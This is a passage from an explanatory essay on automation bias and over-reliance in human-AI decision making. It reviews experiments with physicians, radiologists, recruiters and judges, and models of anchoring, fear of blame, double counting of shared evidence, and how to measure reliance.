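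*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another experiment, which did include that comparison, with 223 health professionals judging simulated cases. Wrong AI recommendations pushed their accuracy well below what they achieved without AI, while right ones made a correct decision about ten times as likely. Whether such a system helps overall therefore depends on how often it is wrong. In experiments with planted errors, researchers choose that rate, and it is usually far higher than in the product they are imitating.

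In ordinary work, the AI's influence can be hard to detect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial with real patients, in which researchers checked whether physicians were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. A program did little better than guessing at identifying which notes came from physicians who had the chatbot's help. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how the physicians would have handled a serious error by the chatbot.

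### Believing the AI is better than it is

The most obvious cause of overweighting is overestimating the AI's accuracy. A person who thinks an AI is right 95% of the time, when it is actually right 75% of the time, counts each of its yes-or-no answers as 4.2 bits of evidence instead of 1.6. She can combine the evidence perfectly and still follow the AI far too often. If that is her only mistake, telling her the true accuracy should fix the problem.

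*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Physicians who saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't. This is weaker evidence about beliefs than it seems, because the ratings came from three other language models and so gave the physicians new information about which recommendations were wrong. The general accuracy figure may have contributed nothing.

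Paying people for right answers is a cleaner test of whether they give AI advice too much weight only because of a mistaken belief about the AI. Payment gives them no information about the AI, so if that belief were the only cause, payment would make no difference. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* found that participants with AI advice overrode wrong advice more often and became more accurate when they had a financial stake. Without AI advice, payment had no meaningful effect on accuracy, so the money hadn't simply made them better at the questions. Some of them must have been able to see that the advice was doubtful but hadn't bothered to think about it.

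### Seeing the AI's answer first

Anchoring is the tendency of the first information people see to pull their later judgements towards it, even when it is irrelevant. If anchoring affects people who use AI, the same recommendation should influence them more when they see it before forming their own view than afterwards. Researchers can therefore isolate anchoring by changing only the order, because the AI's accuracy and the risk of blame for overruling it stay the same.

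Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, divided 19 veterinary radiologists into two groups. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of a particular disease. One group saw the AI's output together with the image, while the other had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the output and could then revise it. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and showed a red flag when the score reached 60%.

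When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% in the other group. The flag itself had a suspiciously large effect:

| AI's confidence score | Flag shown? | Reported by those who saw the AI at once | Reported by those who diagnosed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–59% | No | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% | Yes | 48% | 40% |

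The score determines the flag, so an ideal user who can see the score learns nothing from the flag, and reports should rise only slightly at 60%. Reports jumped there in both groups, which seems to be because users misread the score as a yes-or-no answer. The jump was larger for those who had the AI's output from the start. The difference between the groups came mostly from findings that weren't urgent. On critical findings, the two groups' shares were 67% and 65%.

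On average, the first group did not give the AI too much weight. The AI was right on 94% of findings, compared with 91% for the group that saw it at once and 90% for the group that diagnosed first. On the findings where radiologists usually agree, seeing the AI at once raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when it was wrong. The second group anchored on its own diagnoses, changing only 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. The order affects how much weight people give the AI, but how much they should give it still depends on how good the AI is.

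Newer evidence supports this. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested a diagnostic assistant built on GPT-4 with 70 US physicians. Physicians who saw its analysis before giving their own answers scored 85%, those who answered first scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%. The 3-point difference between the first two groups could be due to chance. But physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

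The order also affected the AI. In a sample of cases where the physician went first, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Asking a physician to commit first may protect her judgement from the AI, but the AI's second opinion is less independent if it reads her answer.

Some order effects seem to be specific to AI text. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read user reviews of products and an AI's summary. The summary swayed their ratings more when it came first, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. If people always anchored on whatever they read first, the reviews should also have had more influence when they came first. This comparison was an exploratory follow-up, so it needs repeating.

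Not everything researchers call anchoring is an error. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they report that the experts' final estimates were weighted 0.55 towards their own earlier estimates and 0.44 towards the AI's, and they interpret the 0.44 as evidence of anchoring. But if the two were equally accurate and their errors were independent, the ideal weight on each would be one half. The experts' average error also fell when they had the AI's help.

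Rosbach and colleagues found better evidence of a problem when they imposed a 10-second time limit, which raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. A deadline can justify more reliance on the AI if it makes one's own estimate worse. In this experiment, however, the AI-assisted estimates that went wrong were further from the truth under time pressure. In these cases, an expert had first put an image on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for genetic testing, and then followed a wrong AI estimate across it. This happened in 38 of 560 judgements (7%), while the AI corrected a mistake in 29. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 may be ordinary changes of mind between sittings.

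### Looking less

Someone who expects the AI to be right may stop examining the case. This differs from giving the AI too much weight in the strict sense, because it makes her own information worse. Even if she combines that information perfectly with the AI's recommendation, she is deciding with less information.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua reports a 2022 field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés to judge the applicants' mathematical ability. Collins (2024) explains in *Human-AI collaboration* that the applicants' data came from an international test of adult skills, so each judgement could be compared with a true score. Randomly chosen recruiters received recommendations from algorithms of differing quality.

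Recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those with the poorer one. They spent less time and effort on each résumé and didn't improve with practice, while those with the poorer AI stayed critical and got better, according to Big Think's account of the results. If the first group always followed its AI, it was exactly as accurate as that AI, so the recruiters with the poorer AI must have beaten the better AI by adding what they saw for themselves. If the first group sometimes overruled its AI, it may also have lost accuracy by doing so after a careless look.

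Dell'Acqua's explanation is that a better AI gives people less reason to make an effort. An invented example shows how this can make the result worse. As in the hospital-stay example, the expected loss is one divided by the total precision. The prior has precision 1, and a careful reading of the résumé adds 2 but takes effort that is as bad for the recruiter as 0.15 units of loss.

| | Loss if she reads | Loss plus effort if she reads | Loss if she doesn't read |
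|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer AI (precision 1) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Better AI (precision 2) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

With the poorer AI she reads, and the loss is 0.25. With the better one, reading is no longer worth the effort to her, and the loss rises to 0.33. Her choice is rational given how she values her effort, like that of the doctor who stopped testing in Chen and colleagues' example. But her employer, who cares about the hires and not her effort, would be better off with the poorer AI. This reverses once the better AI's precision passes 3, because its recommendations alone are then better than the poorer AI and a careful recruiter together.

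The fact-checkers who hurried when the AI was confident lost very little accuracy overall, so checking less carefully doesn't always make decisions much worse. Careful checking matters most when it would catch something the AI missed.

People can also spend less time checking an AI's recommendation without trusting AI more in general. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that met a list of requirements. An AI assistant recommended a plan for each decision, and two of every three plans broke one of the requirements. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. These participants spent less time reviewing the plans and more often accepted flawed ones unchanged, yet their trust in AI was no higher. They did feel that the assistant had understood them better,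 so their belief about the particular answer may have changed even though their general opinion of AI hadn't.

Participants were most likely to miss a broken requirement when the assistant had asked about the same topic. For example, the assistant might ask whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, then make a recommendation that followed their answer but missed the installation deadline. Being asked about installation was no evidence that the recommendation met the deadline, but it seems to have felt like a check.

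Checking can be hard even for people who try. In a pilot study by Zheng and colleagues, 6 of 21 participants noticed a broken requirement, and only one noticed a statement that contradicted its linked source. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who worked with a chatbot that gave some false information. Those who let the most errors through tended to skip the instructions and paste in whole passages. Some of them had doubts, but they asked the same chatbot and accepted its answer. Asking the same source again is a poor way to check its first answer. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted a different AI were more accurate, while ordinary web searches made no such difference.

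### Fear of blame

A person can form the right belief and still follow the AI too often, like the doctor who feared a lawsuit for missing a disease that the AI had flagged. McLaughlin and Spiess model this with a judge who must release or detain a defendant. Let $c_I$ be the loss from detaining someone who would have appeared in court and committed no crime, and $c_{II}$ the loss from releasing someone who commits a crime or fails to appear. The judge should release the defendant when the probability of a crime or failure to appear is at most $c_I/(c_I+c_{II})$.

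Now suppose that an algorithm recommends detention. If the judge releases the defendant anyway and it goes badly, she suffers an extra cost $\Delta_{II}$, such as an audit or a public outcry. Her threshold for these defendants falls to

$$\frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_{II}}.$$

If she also faces an extra cost $\Delta_I$ for wrongly detaining someone the algorithm would have released, her threshold for that group rises to $(c_I+\Delta_I)/(c_I+c_{II}+\Delta_I)$. Either way, she moves towards the recommendation more than the evidence warrants.

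McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the model with a simple case. The judge and the algorithm each have a score for the defendant, and each score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The defendant will cause trouble exactly when the two scores add up to 1 or more. Either kind of mistake counts as a loss of 1 unit, and the algorithm recommends detention when its own score is above one half. The last row adds 2 units of blame when the judge releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice and the defendant causes trouble.

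| | Wrongly detained | Wrongly released | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| With recommendation, no blame | 6.3% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| With recommendation and blame | 10.2% | 3.9% | 14.1% |

The judge still does much better with the algorithm than without it. But the wrongful detentions caused by fear of blame outnumber the wrongful releases it prevents, and the additional mistakes harm defendants, who have no say in how the court treats its judges.

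A judge can give a recommendation too much weight even when no one else would blame them for departing from it. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this happens if the judge treats the recommendation as the normal choice and feels a failure after departing from it as a loss, because people generally feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Abolishing audits wouldn't remove this reason for following the recommendation.

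Here too, asking for probabilities as well as decisions separates the causes. A judge who overrates the algorithm will overstate the risk, while a judge who fears blame will state it correctly and detain the defendant anyway. Fear of blame should also push judges more toward detention than release, since the public hears about crimes by released defendants but rarely about people detained needlessly. As some evidence from real courts, McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study by Albright, which isolated the effect of recommendations on bail decisions and concluded that they change how judges weigh risks. It is plausible that doctors fear blame too, but the experiments with wrong advice carried no risk of a lawsuit, so this fear can't explain much of what they found and would add to it in practice.

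### When following the AI is not an error

Following advice that turns out to be wrong can still be the right choice, as it was for the radiologist whose AI was right in 90% of cases. If an AI is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent of the doctor's, she should overrule it only when her own evidence favours her answer by more than 99 to 1. Even an ideal user would seldom have evidence that strong, so she would follow nearly all of the AI's wrong recommendations. She would appear to have extreme automation bias if it were measured by the share of wrong advice she accepts.

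In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 exam-style questions alone. They then saw the answer from an AI called CORA, along with the passages it cited from the medical literature. They judged whether the passages supported CORA's answer and could change their own. CORA's errors were its own, not planted by the researchers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

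Chanda and colleagues warn that citations created a safety risk. When a physician was right and CORA wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. This looks like a serious case of overweighting until one also counts the cases in which CORA was right and the physician wrong:

| | Cases where only one of them was right at first | CORA was the one who was right | Physicians right in the end |
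|---|---|---|---|
| A citation seemed to support CORA | 144 | 121 (84%) | 101 |
| No citation seemed to | 75 | 50 (67%) | 40 |

If the physicians had adopted CORA's answer every time, they would have been right in 121 of the first group of cases and 50 of the second. They gave CORA too little weight in both groups, including the one that contains the alarming figure. Over all 736 answers, the same counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, about 5 points more than the physicians with its help. The citations were also evidence that an answer was correct, since CORA was right on 93% of questions where most raters saw support and 66% of the others. The 15 right answers that physicians gave up are a loss, but they don't show that physicians should trust supported answers less. To save those 15 without losing more elsewhere, the physicians would need a way to tell misleading citations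 from sound ones.

An essay in the medical journal *JAMA* argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also beats the two together, so physicians who supervise it may make care worse, Medical Economics reports. The claim is about real users, whose interventions do more harm than good once they have little to add, since ideal users could always match the AI by copying it.

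A person's marginal value, $v(H\mid A)$, is the value her information adds for an ideal user who already has the AI's. If it is zero, always following the AI doesn't make the decision worse, but it is unclear why she is involved. Her marginal value also depends on how hard she looks. A recruiter who has stopped reading résumés knows so little about them that she is right to follow the AI on every one. If she made a mistake, it was her earlier decision that the résumés weren't worth reading.

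## Counting the same evidence twice

Someone who studies every case carefully and knows exactly how accurate the AI is can still conclude too much from its advice, because she and the AI may be relying on the same evidence. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on a chest X-ray and suspects pneumonia, and the AI, which uses only the image, also reports pneumonia. If the shadow is an old scar, it may well have misled both of them, so the AI's agreement is less of a second opinion than it feels.

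When a disease is rare, even a slight tendency for the physician and the AI to make the same errors matters a lot. In the example of the disease that affects 1 patient in 1,000, flags from both the physician and an equally accurate AI meant an 83% chance of disease if their errors were independent. Now suppose the AI reproduces the physician's answer in one patient out of ten, because both respond to the same feature of the image, and their errors are independent in the rest. Among 100,000 patients, both flag 51 of the sick and 109 of the healthy, and in 100 of those 109 the AI has reproduced the physician's mistake. Two flags therefore mean only a 32% chance of disease, or 11% if the AI reproduces her answer in half of all patients. A physician who treats the AI as independent will estimate 83% no matter how often it reproduces her answer.

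### Repeated numbers in the laboratory

Correlation neglect isn't specific to AI. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked students in Bonn to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and its average with each of the other three. Both groups had the same information, since anyone who knows A's estimate can work out the others from the averages.

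In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best answer was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Someone who simply averages these gets 9.88, because A's estimate of 12 then counts for 62.5% of the answer instead of 25%. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The true number was 10, so double counting helped here. Double counting makes estimates swing too far towards whichever source is repeated, which can be up or down. But over the ten tasks, participants who saw the averages earned about €2.70 less than the others, nearly half of what people typically earned for accuracy.

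Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0, for someone who fully corrected for the repetition, to 1, for someone who took the numbers at face value. The median was 0.68, but most people scored close to 0 or 1. Tripling the pay made people spend longer on the tasks but barely changed the median, which was 0.65. In a version with only two computers and one average, the median was 0. It rose to 0.25 with two computers and more messages, although the arithmetic was no harder. Most participants got the right answer when they worked on both the repeated and the unrepeated version, so people could evidently do the sum, but many didn't notice that they needed to.

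These participants had passed a test on exactly how the averages were produced. A radiologist who notices that she and the AI have read the same image still doesn't know which parts of it influenced the AI, so she can't work out how much to discount its recommendation for the overlap.

### A model of shared cues

Amin and colleagues built a model to show when double counting makes AI help harmful. The unknown fact $Y$ is a number, such as the length of a hospital stay, and the loss is the squared error. The prior has precision $\tau_0$. There are many small cues about $Y$, all equally precise and with independent errors. The human averages the cues she has into her reading $H$, with precision $\tau_H$. The AI averages the cues it has into its output $A$, with precision $\tau_A$, and a better AI is one with more cues.

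The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{cues that both have}}{\text{all the AI's cues}}.$$

Amin and colleagues then split the AI's output into a part that repeats the human's reading and a part that is new to her:

$$A = \lambda H + (1-\lambda)\tilde A.$$

The error in the new part, $\tilde A$, is independent of the error in $H$, and its precision is

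$$\tilde\tau = \frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{1/\tau_A - \lambda^2/\tau_H}.$$

An ideal user treats $\tilde A$ as the evidence and ignores the repetition, so her loss is $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H+\tilde\tau)$.

Suppose the human and the AI each have three cues and share two of them, so the overlap is two thirds. If each cue has a precision of one third, then $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ are both 1, and $\tilde\tau$, the precision the human gains from the AI's recommendation, is 0.2. This is less than the 0.33 precision of the AI's one new cue because, in this model, the human knows only her overall impression and not the separate cues behind it, so she can't subtract the two shared cues exactly.

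Someone with correlation neglect does no subtracting at all. She knows how precise the AI is but treats its errors as independent of her own, and so weights the prior, her reading and the AI's output by $\tau_0$, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$. With $T=\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A$, her expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}.$$

The first term is the loss she would have if the errors were independent. The second arises because shared cues make both readings err in the same direction, so the errors add up instead of partly cancelling. The second term is twice the product of the errors' covariance, $\lambda/\tau_H$, and the weights on the two readings, $\tau_H/T$ and $\tau_A/T$. Not all of it is due to misuse, because shared cues also reduce what an ideal user could learn from the AI.

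The next table takes the case where the prior and the human both have precision 1 and the overlap is 0.67.

| AI's precision | Loss, human alone | Loss, AI alone | Loss, human who double counts | Loss, ideal user with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.511 | 0.491 |
| 0.68 | 0.500 | 0.595 | 0.500 | 0.475 |
| 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.10 | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.447 |
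| 1.40 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

If the AI's precision is below 0.68, a human who double counts does worse with its help than without it. Between 0.68 and about 1.10, the two together do better than either could alone, which is complementarity. Above 1.10, the AI alone does better than the two together. An ideal user always benefits from the AI's help, though at a precision of 1.40 she is barely better than the AI, which by then has nearly all of her cues.

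In general, help from the AI does harm when $\tau_A$ is below $(\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\lambda-1)$. This can happen only if the overlap is above one half, meaning that more of the AI's cues are repeated than new. Amin and colleagues find three patterns as the AI improves:

| Overlap | Weak AI | Stronger AI | Strongest AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Human with AI is best | Human with AI is best | AI alone is best |
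| 0.5 to 0.75 | Human alone is best | Human with AI is best | AI alone is best |
| Above 0.75 | Human alone is best | AI alone is best once it is more precise than the human | AI alone is best |

The boundary is 0.75 when the prior and the human are equally precise. In general, it is $\tfrac12 + \tau_H/[2(\tau_0+\tau_H)]$, so complementarity persists at higher overlap when the human is an expert.

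In this example, a weak AI does a small amount of harm, at most raising the loss from 0.500 to 0.511, at a precision of about 0.29. The missed benefit is larger. When the AI is as precise as the human, she gains 0.018 from its help, while an ideal user would gain 0.045.

Amin and colleagues conclude that AI will inevitably do better alone than with a human if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This depends on how much information the AI can get. In the example, suppose the cues available to the AI limit its precision to 1.0, because a third of what the human knows comes from talking to the patient. The AI then never reaches 1.10, and the human with the AI remains the best choice even though she double counts.

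The thresholds also assume that the overlap stays the same as the AI improves. Amin and colleagues justify this by supposing that the AI picks up cues at random from a fixed pool. If the human already has two thirds of the pool, about two thirds of the AI's cues will be familiar to her, however many it picks up. The overlap would change if developers gave an image-reading AI access to patients' records, or if doctors stopped looking at what the AI covers. Researchers have yet to measure the overlap in a real field such as radiology, so nobody can yet say which of the three patterns applies there.

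The model also covers only one error and assumes normally distributed signals. Adding a second error can reverse its prediction. If the human in the example underestimates the AI's precision by more than a third, she gains from its help at every level of precision, despite the double counting. Finally, nobody in the model learns from experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of five years of clinical use of an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs, found that disagreements between radiologists and the AI fell sharply after its introduction but still varied widely among radiologists. The radiologists adapted, but fewer disagreements can mean either that people use the AI better or that they just follow it more.

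### The radiology experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested professionals for both errors in one experiment. The 227 radiologists assessed patients from a set of 324 Stanford records and always saw the X-ray. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the clinical history, which gave four conditions. For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to estimate its probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

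Beforehand, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy and saw its predictions for 50 example X-rays. They also had to answer a question about whether the AI used the clinical history (it didn't), so they knew it used only the same X-ray they were looking at.

Radiologists differ greatly in skill, which would make comparisons between different people less precise, so each worked in all four conditions. Most (159) saw 60 patients once, 15 in each condition. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The second and third groups show how the same radiologist's opinion of the same patient changes when she sees the AI's prediction.

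The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC for telling sick patients from healthy ones was 0.85. A simple statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided one reached 0.88, so the AI and the radiologist each had information the other lacked.

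The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the verdict of the five chest specialists, counted as 0 or 1. Error averaged about 0.23 when radiologists saw neither the AI's predictions nor the history. Seeing the history reduced it by 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions did not reduce it on average, although the radiologists' probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's. They also took slightly longer over each patient.

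The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. The AI's help made radiologists more accurate when it predicted with confidence that a finding was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was in the middle of the range. It also helped when the radiologists had been unsure themselves, but made them less accurate when they had been confident that the finding was absent. Too few patients had very high AI predictions to tell what happened in those cases.

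Forty-eight percent of the radiologists improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would. Martin (2026) reanalysed the data in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* and found larger gains among radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy.

### Why neglected dependence can do harm

Giving the AI too little weight can't explain why radiologists did worse with its help. A radiologist who adjusts her belief too little in response to the AI may fail to make a helpful change to her decision, but she won't make a harmful one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds for any threshold and any combination of signals, provided she gives her own evidence its full weight.

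Someone who ignores the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's can adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding, a radiologist puts this patient's chance at 30%, and the AI's estimate is 20%. The AI's estimate is above the base rate, so by itself it is evidence for the finding. If she treats it as independent of her own reading, she multiplies her odds by 1.4 and reaches 38%. If her threshold for follow-up is one third, she now recommends it, even though the AI's estimate was lower than hers.

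An ideal user would compare the AI's estimate with the one it usually gives for patients who look like this to the radiologist. If the AI normally gives 35% for patients with the shadow that brought her to 30%, its 20% is evidence against the finding, and her estimate should fall, perhaps to 25%. Underweighting the AI would make her mistake smaller, but she would still move in the wrong direction. If she treated its estimate as a quarter as strong as it appears, she would reach 32%, and the decision would stay the same.

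The radiologists seem to have made this kind of mistake. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, while an ideal user would have lowered them.

### Estimating both errors

The researchers measured the two errors with the Grether model, which weights the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own separately. The probability she gave for the same patient without the AI shows what her own evidence was. It is harder to work out how much the AI's prediction should have added.

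They calculated this in two main ways. The correct calculation allows for what the radiologist already knew. The researchers trained a machine-learning program to predict the specialists' verdict from both the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's predictions, then subtracted the radiologist's log odds from the program's to get the AI's new evidence. The naive calculation ignores the radiologist's reading and compares the AI's prediction with the base rate, as in the example above. The researchers then checked which calculation better predicted the probabilities radiologists gave when they saw the AI's predictions. Because a radiologist might read the same X-ray a little differently on another day, they used other radiologists' readings of the same patient to correct for random variation.

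The naive version fitted much better, so the radiologists responded to the AI as though its evidence were independent of their own. It was plainly not independent, because among patients with the same verdict from the specialists, those given higher probabilities by the AI also got higher probabilities from the unaided radiologists. The radiologists' weights, about a quarter for the AI's evidence and nearly one for their own, come from the naive version.

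The researchers also grouped the readings by how ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own would affect them. The table shows how the AI's help changed the radiologists' average error, and how much the error would have changed if they had used the AI ideally.

| What the naive calculation does | Share of readings | Change in radiologists' error | Change for an ideal user |
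|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The harm occurs where the theory predicts it. The three observed changes, weighted by their shares, almost cancel out, which matches the lack of an average gain. An ideal user's error would have fallen by about 0.08, or roughly a third. Some of that fall would come from better use of the radiologists' own readings, because the program also learned how reliable each radiologist's probabilities were. The model with both errors correctly predicts the direction of all three changes but greatly underestimates their size, so it does not fully explain what the radiologists did.

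The evidence that radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own is stronger than the evidence that they underweighted the AI. When the researchers first corrected the radiologists' unaided probabilities to match how often findings were present, they estimated weights of 0.60 for the AI's evidence and 0.64 for the radiologists' own, so by this estimate the radiologists hardly favoured their own evidence. The model in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best, though none of the models the researchers tried fitted well.

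Radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and the AI helped most in these cases. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that fear of liability makes radiologists willing to raise a probability because of the AI but reluctant to lower one.

### What if the specialists were wrong?

All these results depend on the verdicts of the five specialists, which may be wrong. The researchers averaged the specialists' probabilities and counted a finding as present if the average was above 50%, so a patient at 51% counted as sick and one at 49% as healthy. If the AI tends to be uncertain about the same patients as the specialists, some of the apparent harm could come from arbitrary verdicts. Like the radiologists, the specialists worked from the images, so if both groups made a mistake that the AI avoided, the researchers would count the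 AI as wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues reply that nothing better exists for most of these findings. Doctors can establish that a heart is enlarged only through imaging, surgery or an autopsy. When a definitive test exists, patients get it only if someone already suspects the disease, so using test results would leave out most of the patients judged healthy. They argue that patients would benefit if diagnoses were closer to the combined opinion of several experienced experts, and point out that the FDA often uses similar standards to evaluate medical AI. Duggan, Reicher and Shetty (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, also argue for combining several readers' opinions. They compared individual readings and majority votes with panel discussions, whereas averaging separate probabilities involves no discussion.

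The researchers also repeated the analysis with other standards. In one version they left out the 27% of cases where the average was too close to 50% to call. In others they lowered the cut-off to 30%, used the average probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict, or replaced the specialists with the other radiologists in the experiment. The pattern of gains and losses stayed much the same. This is good evidence that arbitrary verdicts on borderline cases didn't produce the pattern, because it would then have weakened or vanished among the clear cases.

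The reply is less convincing as a defence of the claim that the AI is more accurate than most radiologists. If the other radiologists in the experiment set the standard for a correct answer, the AI is more accurate than only 43% to 48% of radiologists, instead of 78%. That standard may favour the radiologists, because they probably share habits with one another, but the 78% figure clearly depends on who decides what counts as correct. The average effect of the AI's help also varies with the standard, from a reduction in error of 0.006 to an increase of 0.019. Under every standard, the benefit from the AI's help fell far short of what an ideal user could have gained.

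### Dividing the cases

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's evidence with their own, a hospital might do better by keeping the two separate. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to use the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. A radiologist's reading costs about $10 with or without the prediction, and the AI's costs nothing. The calculation uses the observed results directly, so it doesn't depend on the model of the two errors.

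For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take over more cases, but never more than 51%, and they should decide most of these without seeing the AI's prediction. Seeing the prediction improved radiologists' judgements mainly when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and in those cases the AI alone did even better. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and did best without seeing its prediction.

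With ideal users, the best division of cases would be quite different. Above $100, a rapidly growing share would go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Even at $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because an ideal user would always agree with it on those cases and reviewing them would waste her time.

A radiologist working alone spends 2.8 minutes on each patient, and her mistakes do as much harm as 12.4 missed findings per 100 cases. Dividing the cases between her and the AI to minimize this harm also saves $4.90 of her time per patient. These figures are for one finding at a time, but a real X-ray can show several, and the AI may be confident about one and uncertain about another. The figures also assume that radiologists would read their share of the cases as they did in the experiment. But a radiologist who knows that she gets only the cases the AI was uncertain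 about knows something about its prediction, even without seeing it.

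## Following the AI on the wrong cases

Most people who work with an AI have to decide on each case whether to follow it, a choice the radiologist is spared when the cases are divided in advance. People can follow the AI about as often as they should and still follow it on the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues identified this error through two findings that seem to conflict. In many experiments, people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. But often most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which is usually defined as over-reliance.

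Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, so exactly one of them is right each time. In 50 cases the image is sharp and the AI is right 90% of the time. In the other 50 the image is blurred and it is right 30% of the time. The person follows the AI in 35 cases of each kind. On average, this happens:

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Overruled right advice | Overruled wrong advice | Correct |
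|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp images | 31.5 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 33 |
| Blurred images | 10.5 | 24.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 21 |
| All | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 | 54 |

She makes 46 mistakes, but would have made only 40 if she had followed the AI every time. By the usual definition, her main problem is still over-reliance, because 28 of her 46 mistakes come from accepting wrong advice.

Counting how often a person follows wrong advice can mislead, because the count depends on how often she follows the AI as well as on how well she chooses when to follow it. Suppose the AI is right in a share $q$ of disagreements and she follows it at a rate $\gamma$ regardless of the case. She then accepts wrong advice in $(1-q)\gamma$ of disagreements and rejects right advice in $q(1-\gamma)$. The first share is larger whenever $\gamma > q$, so anyone who follows the AI more often than it is right will seem to over-rely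 on it. But as long as $q$ is above one half, following the AI in more cases raises her expected score.

Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use a definition of over-reliance that distorts the count further by including cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake independently. Another ten use two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, which leave such cases out. One is the share of right advice that people adopt after starting with a wrong answer, and the other is the share of wrong advice that they reject after starting with a right one. In the example these are 70% and 30%. The two shares add up to 100% for anyone who follows right and wrong advice equally often, so a sum above 100% is a sign that people can tell right advice from wrong. But 100% on each measure is the wrong target, because even an ideal user who knew only whether the image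 was sharp would score 75% and 87.5%.

### Splitting the loss in two

Guo and colleagues replace these counts with four scores:

- The baseline, $R_\varnothing$, is the better of always following the AI and never following it. In the example it is 60, because the person alone would get 40.
- The benchmark, $R$, is the score of an ideal user who picks one of the two answers in each case, knowing how likely each is to be right. She follows the AI on sharp images and the person on blurred ones, and gets 45 + 35 = 80.
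- The mis-reliant benchmark, $R^m$, is the best score an ideal user could get if she had to follow the AI as often as the real person does.
- The real person's score, $B$, is 54.

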